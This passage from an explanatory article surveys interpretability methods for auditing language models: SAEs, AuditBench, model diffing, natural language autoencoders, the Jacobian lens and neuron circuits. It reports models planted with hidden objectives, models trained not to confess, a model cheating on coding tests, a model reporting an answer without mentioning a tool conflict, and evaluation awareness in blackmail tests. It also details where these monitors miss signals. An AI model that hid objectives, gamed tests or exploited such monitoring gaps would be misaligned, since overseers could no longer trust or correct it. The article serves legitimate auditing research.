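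To make the game repeatable, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text without the invented documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a different agent and an SAE trained only on generic text. The agents had to find the root cause, which was that the model knew its odd habits exploited reward-model errors. Adding the SAE did not reliably help them. The agents' reports cited latents for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias, probably because the SAE's training text contained too little about it.

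Training the SAE on the missing documents would help, but an auditor who has those documents may not need an SAE. When the agents could search only the early training text, they often looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench has many more targets, with 56 models in total. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, using two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, were obvious, while others, such as giving researchers from Anthropic nothing but praise, appeared only in certain situations.

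An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right. For the SAE tool, the researchers recorded the 50 most active latents at each token of 50 generic prompts. A language model then discarded any token whose latents had no common theme.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
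| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many generated openings for the model to complete as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many generated prompts that make the model write the user's side | 53.2% |

The SAE provided little benefit on any type of target. It helped most with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. The chat-only agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs, and the agent with the SAE in 8 of 16. Latents about AI governance and criticism of government led the SAE agent to ask about AI policy until the bias became clear. Several other tools succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the same model. The researchers had also used this model while developing their tools, so the result may be too favourable.

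In another case, the agent missed a good clue in the latents. The target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. One latent had the label "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

These results count against the claim that SAEs are especially good for discovery, but a stronger investigator might have used the same latents better. Generic prompts may never trigger a behaviour that depends on who the user is, and none of the tools that read or alter the model's activations helped uncover its favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. The SAE was a public one trained on the original Llama model, so it could not have learned latents for anything the fine-tuning added.

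### Audits of production models

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has about 26 pages on the model's internals, including tests that suppress its representations of being evaluated. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that some of these representations were active on emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed the representations, the model mentioned being tested much less often and sometimes misbehaved more.

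The intervention is better evidence than a label, because it shows that the representations affected behaviour. It also casts doubt on the model's good behaviour in those tests. But even with the representations suppressed, the model was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so the intervention doesn't show that it was secretly misaligned.

Anthropic used an SAE to search Claude Mythos Preview's training transcripts. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the SAE covered a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and had latents for strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion and hidden backdoors. *Section 4b*, from the same summary, describes an automated system that flagged transcripts using latents for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress.

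This falls between detection and discovery. People chose the concepts in advance but didn't know which transcripts they would find. A transcript with an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour could still be flagged if it also involved something like deception, but not if it activated none of the chosen latents.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Model diffing narrows the search to what training changed. An auditor runs the old and new versions of a model on the same text, then subtracts one set of activations from the other or looks for latents that fire more often in the new version. If only a thousand of 12 million latents changed noticeably, a person could examine all of them.

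This kind of comparison supported Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted by Transformer, that recognition of evaluation scenarios "grew more salient during training". Sheshadri and colleagues also cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who had an AI agent compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. The fine-tuning was narrow, which may leave clearer traces than ordinary training.

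Comparing two versions of a model can't reveal a problem they share. The hidden-objective model learned about reward-model bias in the first stage of training and learned to act on it in the second. Comparing the model before and after the second stage might reveal that it had started adding chocolate to recipes, but miss the idea of reward-model bias behind that behavior. When the auditing agents could search all the training data, they made a similar mistake by looking mainly at data from the later stage.

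The dictionary can also create false differences between models. A crosscoder can use shared latents to reconstruct several layers, or the same layer in two models. In the two-model case, each latent has a separate decoder vector for each model, and the auditor compares the vectors' lengths. If the old model's vector is close to zero, the feature appears to be new.

An L1 penalty can produce this result for a feature that both models have. Suppose a feature has strength 0.3 in the old model and 1 in the new one, and the crosscoder reconstructs these strengths as $u$ and $v$. Its loss is

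$$(0.3-u)^2 + (1-v)^2 + \lambda(u+v)$$

The best values are $u = 0.3 - \lambda/2$ and $v = 1 - \lambda/2$, or zero if the formula is negative. With $\lambda = 0.2$, they are 0.2 and 0.9, and the latent correctly appears in both models. With $\lambda = 0.6$, they are 0 and 0.7, so the latent seems to belong only to the new model, although training merely strengthened it. TopK avoids this error because it doesn't penalize strength. An auditor can also check by training a linear probe for the supposedly new concept on the old model.

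### Describing activations in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary English, so it has no latents to label, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built NLAs from two copies of the model they wanted to study. The verbalizer receives one activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only this text and produces an estimate $R(z)$ of the activation. Training lowers the average error

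$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

This loss doesn't require descriptions to be true, or even readable. The researchers kept the text readable by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

NLAs helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where it answered in Russian, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began and suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. An auditor would have been unlikely to train a probe for whether the model represented the user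 as a native Russian speaker.

In another case, an SAE helped to check an NLA. Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum using a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that result. The researchers then traced how SAE latents affected the answer and found that one for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

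### What the descriptions leave out

Rare concepts are less of a problem for an NLA than for an SAE in at least one respect. The training of the NLA for the hidden-objective model did not include the invented Oxford documents, yet its output sometimes mentioned the Oxford study. The NLA began as a copy of the audited model, so it already had the knowledge and the words. Agents using it could find the root cause without access to the training data.

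But this worked only at the right layer. An NLA for a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models, so an auditor who used only that layer would have missed the cause.

The loss rewards an NLA very little for describing small signals. If a concept accounts for 1% of an activation's variance, describing it can raise the explained variance by at most about one percentage point, so other details may take up the limited space. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports results consistent with this in NLAs for Qwen3-8B. All test scores improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing the historical period of a book or the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving.

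An NLA also takes a lot of compute to run. It writes 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to run on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so auditors have to sample. If 10 tokens in a 5,000-token answer carry the signal, a random sample of 50 misses all of them about 90% of the time. An SAE can cover every token, so it is useful for deciding where to apply an NLA.

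Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens per transcript to look for signs that Opus 4.6 knew it was in a test. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never said it suspected a test. On the blackmail evaluation, however, the model stated its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. Sampling too few tokens doesn't fully explain these misses, because the NLA's descriptions often omitted the suspicion even for tokens right next to where the model stated it.

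NLAs also invent details. A description of a text about Korean history may name a source that the text never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by having a language model reward true ones during a short final phase of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

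A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence of a good explanation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions from a natural language autoencoder picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were still better than the descriptions at classifying the same activations. Having a stronger model read the text may sometimes be enough. Qwen3-8B identified a writer's native language more accurately from the descriptions than from the text, but from the text alone, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B.

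NLAs can also describe the difference between two models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this on models trained to conceal a secret word and recovers the word for most of them. The most informative tokens come before the user's prompt, so the fine-tuned model doesn't have to generate anything. The method is worse than the best diffing techniques at detecting emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave more broadly.

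### Words the model is disposed to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues introduce the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later. For layer $\ell$, it uses the average effect of a small change in the activation at token $t$ on the final layer at token $t'$, which is the same token or a later one:

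$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

They averaged this over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual output step scores every token in the vocabulary. The auditor reads the highest-scoring tokens.

The lens revealed the words "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit biases in reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code. The researchers already knew what was wrong with both models, so these were tests of the method rather than discoveries. In other tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" suggested that a model recognised that it was being evaluated, and removing those representations sometimes exposed malicious behaviour.

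The lens doesn't depend on having enough examples of a concept to train a latent for it, but it only covers concepts that correspond to a single token. Vocabularies usually give common words their own token and split rare names into several, so concepts that are rare in text may still be missing. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) partly addresses this by scoring longer phrases, but it can only score phrases that have already been proposed.

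Gurnee and colleagues also found that most of the model's features lie outside the set that the lens can read. In its summary of the work, Anthropic reports that without the readable features, Claude could still speak fluently and recall simple facts but lost its more complex reasoning. The lens might therefore miss a harmful habit that doesn't need such reasoning.

### Circuits made of neurons

An auditor can also avoid dictionaries by going back to the model's own neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. They compared sentences such as "The parents are" and "The parent is", and gave each neuron the score

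$$\Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Here $\Delta v$ is how much the neuron's activation differs between the two sentences, and $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one. The score estimates how much of that preference depends on the neuron. The researchers kept the highest-scoring neurons, set all the others to their average values, and checked whether the model still preferred the correct verb.

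A circuit of about 200 neurons reproduced the preference almost perfectly, and it was as small as one built from SAE latents. SAEs had done better in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the output of a whole block of neurons, where each number mixes many neurons together. Using individual neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and estimating the gradient more accurately closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

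The list has no missing entries in this case, because it contains every neuron. But an auditor reading it can still miss concepts, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A rare concept might be spread faintly across neurons that people would label with something more common. The verb test can't settle whether this happens, because it involves a common concept: whether a noun is singular or plural matters in almost every English sentence. The method also starts from examples of the behaviour, so it can help explain a problem an auditor has already seen, but it can't find one that hasn't yet appeared.
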